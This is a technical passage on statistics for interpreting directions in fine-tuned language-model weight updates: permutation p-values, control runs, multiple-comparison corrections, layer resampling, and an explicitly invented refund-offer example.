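The cosine in the first step is not enough if somebody may have reordered a model's hidden units. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of its test for this case, which matches the hidden units of two models twice, once by the outputs of W_gate and once by those of W_up. Reordering the units changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. On 141 independent pairs, the results were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, but Zhu and colleagues have no proof that this always holds.

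### How many runs a p-value needs

The p-value formula for reordered copies also applies to matched controls. If one real run and n control runs each receive a score, such as the strength of a chosen direction, and b controls score at least as high as the real run, then

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

With n control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that 19, 99 or 999 replicates all give a false-positive rate of exactly 5% at this threshold.

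A common mistake is to calculate the p-value as b/n, which gives zero whenever the real run beats every control. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this raises the false positive rate. Estimating percentiles from few draws causes a similar problem. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 random directions per baseline and counted how often the real vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile. A vector with no special effect would beat all 20 one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time, so the false positive rate is higher than the nominal 2.5%.

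Training 19 controls takes a lot of compute, but repeating the real run as well can reduce the total number of runs. *Exact testing with random permutations* distinguishes Monte Carlo tests, which draw new data under the null hypothesis, from permutation tests, which rearrange the labels of existing data. With three real and three control runs, there are 20 ways to label three of the six as real. If the three real runs score highest, only the true labelling gives such a large difference, so p = 1/20 = 0.05 with six runs instead of 20. With four real and four control runs, the same outcome gives p = 1/70, or about 0.014.

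The direction must come from a separate run, because a run always scores highly on its own top direction. The score must also change when the real and control groups are swapped. If it doesn't, as when comparing overlap within and between groups, the smallest possible p-value with three runs per group is 2/20 = 0.1.

Giving each real run a control with the same seed removes some noise but allows fewer labellings, because the test can only swap labels within a pair. Three pairs allow 2³ = 8 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8. Getting below 0.05 takes five pairs, which lower that minimum to 1/32.

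### Testing thousands of directions

A model with 24 layers and seven matrices per layer has 168 matrices. Testing the top 16 directions of each means 2,688 tests, and at a threshold of 5%, about 134 directions would pass even if training had no effect on any of them. With 19 controls, a direction passes only if the real run beats every control on it. The formula b/n would give each of these directions a p-value of zero, so they would all remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

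*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem using a BERT model whose weights are all random. The paper correlated the main directions of the model's activations with whether film reviews were positive, and some directions passed the 5% significance threshold. Its title refers to a brain-scan study in which uncorrected tests found activity in a dead fish.

The simplest correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 2,688 tests, this requires p-values below about 0.000019, which would take 53,759 control runs. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes a better method from brain imaging, which takes the highest score over all directions in each control run or rearrangement and compares each real direction with these maxima. A false positive in any direction requires the largest real score to exceed the threshold set by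 the maxima, so 19 controls are enough again.

The scores need a common scale before comparing them across matrices, or nearly every maximum will come from the noisiest matrix. One way to do this is to divide each score by the typical score for that matrix in the control runs.

*Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* describes an alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported directions. It does not solve the shortage of runs. With 19 controls, all 2,688 directions would have to reach the smallest possible p-value before any could pass at 5%, and with 99 controls, 538 would have to.

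Matrices in the same layer are not independent, because they share inputs and error signals. If measurements within a layer had a correlation of 0.5, the 168 matrices would carry as much information as 168/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 42 independent ones, and the standard error would double. Altaf therefore resampled whole layers, repeatedly drawing 24 with replacement and recalculating the average each time.

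Comparing layers within one run doesn't measure how much the result varies between runs. In Altaf's preference experiment, scrambling the labels raised stable rank by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.4. But repeating the training with the real labels also raised it by 0.1 points. The interval describes how the difference varies between layers in this pair of runs, so it is weak evidence that scrambling caused the difference.

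The best solution is to treat the whole run as the unit. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* does this with brain images, rearranging them whole to preserve the dependence within each one. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a similar method for language models, resampling training seeds and test examples together. This method needs more than two runs, because with only two, sampling with replacement picks the same run twice half of the time.

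Zhu and colleagues can combine p-values across layers because their test randomly reorders the hidden units in each layer independently. Control training runs don't provide independent randomness for each layer, so p-values based on them can't be combined in the same way.

### An invented update, tested step by step

In this invented example, a team fully fine-tunes a 24-layer model on customer-service conversations in which the assistant often offers refunds. One attention output matrix is 896×896 and has a norm of 60, and its update ΔW has a norm of 3. The top four directions of ΔW, d₁ to d₄, have singular values of 0.90, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.21.

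The cosine between the old and new weights is 0.999, as expected for a parent and its fine-tune. Simulated rounding gives a floor of about 0.01, well below all four singular values. In the product W_O W_V, d₃ disappears because a change in the value matrix cancels it. The team therefore drops d₃ as movement along a parameter symmetry.

For a random matrix of this size and norm, the largest singular value is about 2 × 3/√896 ≈ 0.20. The other three directions pass, d₄ only just. The team now trains three more models on the same data with new seeds, and three controls on the same conversations with the refund offers replaced by other sentences. For each update, it computes uᵀΔWv, the strength with which the update maps a candidate's input direction v to its output direction u:

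| Direction | Original run | Three repeats | Three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.90 | 0.84, 0.81, 0.86 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.80 |
| d₂ | 0.60 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.55 | 0.04, −0.02, 0.03 |
| d₄ | 0.21 | all within ±0.01 | all within ±0.01 |

The strongest direction, d₁, passes the spectral test by a wide margin and recurs in every repeat, but it is just as strong without refunds. Seven of the 20 possible labellings give a difference at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.35. The direction probably reflects customer-service text or fine-tuning in general.

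The weakest direction, d₄, does not recur in the repeats. If it were a planted direction in plain noise, it should have appeared in them at about 0.06. Uneven inputs could have raised it above the noise edge.

That leaves d₂, which averages 0.52 in the repeats and 0.02 in the controls. No other labelling of the six runs gives as large a difference for any of the model's 2,688 directions, so p = 0.05 even after correction for multiple comparisons. This is the smallest p-value possible with six runs, and a fourth run of each kind would allow stronger evidence.

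Finally, the team subtracts 0.60u₂v₂ᵀ from the original fine-tuned matrix. The share of test conversations with a refund offer falls from 82% to 31%. Subtracting any one of 99 random pieces of equal strength leaves the share between 80% and 83%, so p = 1/100. Subtracting d₁ leaves it at 79%, which is a harder comparison because d₁ is a strong direction of the same update. The results support all four claims for d₂, but the remaining 31% suggests that other parts of the model also produce refund offers.

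### When there is only one released checkpoint

Often an analyst has a base model and one fine-tuned version, without the training data or the means to repeat the training. The analyst can still check ancestry, rounding, coordinates and spectrum, and can still run interventions. Testing a random direction takes far less compute than a training run, so the analyst can compare a direction with hundreds of random ones. These tests can show that a direction is strong and that it affects behaviour in this model.

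Baselines from a single training run cannot show that the direction would recur in another run or that it depends on the content of the data. Resampling layers or test questions doesn't help, because every sample comes from the same run. If the release is a LoRA adapter, the output directions are safer to interpret than the input directions.

Other fine-tunes of the same base can provide partial evidence. If the direction also appears in models trained on unrelated data, it is probably not specific to the data in question. Its absence from those models is weaker evidence that it is specific, because public models also differ in learning rate, optimiser and length of training. These differences also mean that ranking the checkpoint against 19 public fine-tunes does not give a valid p-value, since the models were not equally likely to take each rank. An analyst who has the compute for some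 training could fine-tune the base on ordinary instructions. If the direction appeared there too, that would be evidence against specificity, even though the original training remained unknown.
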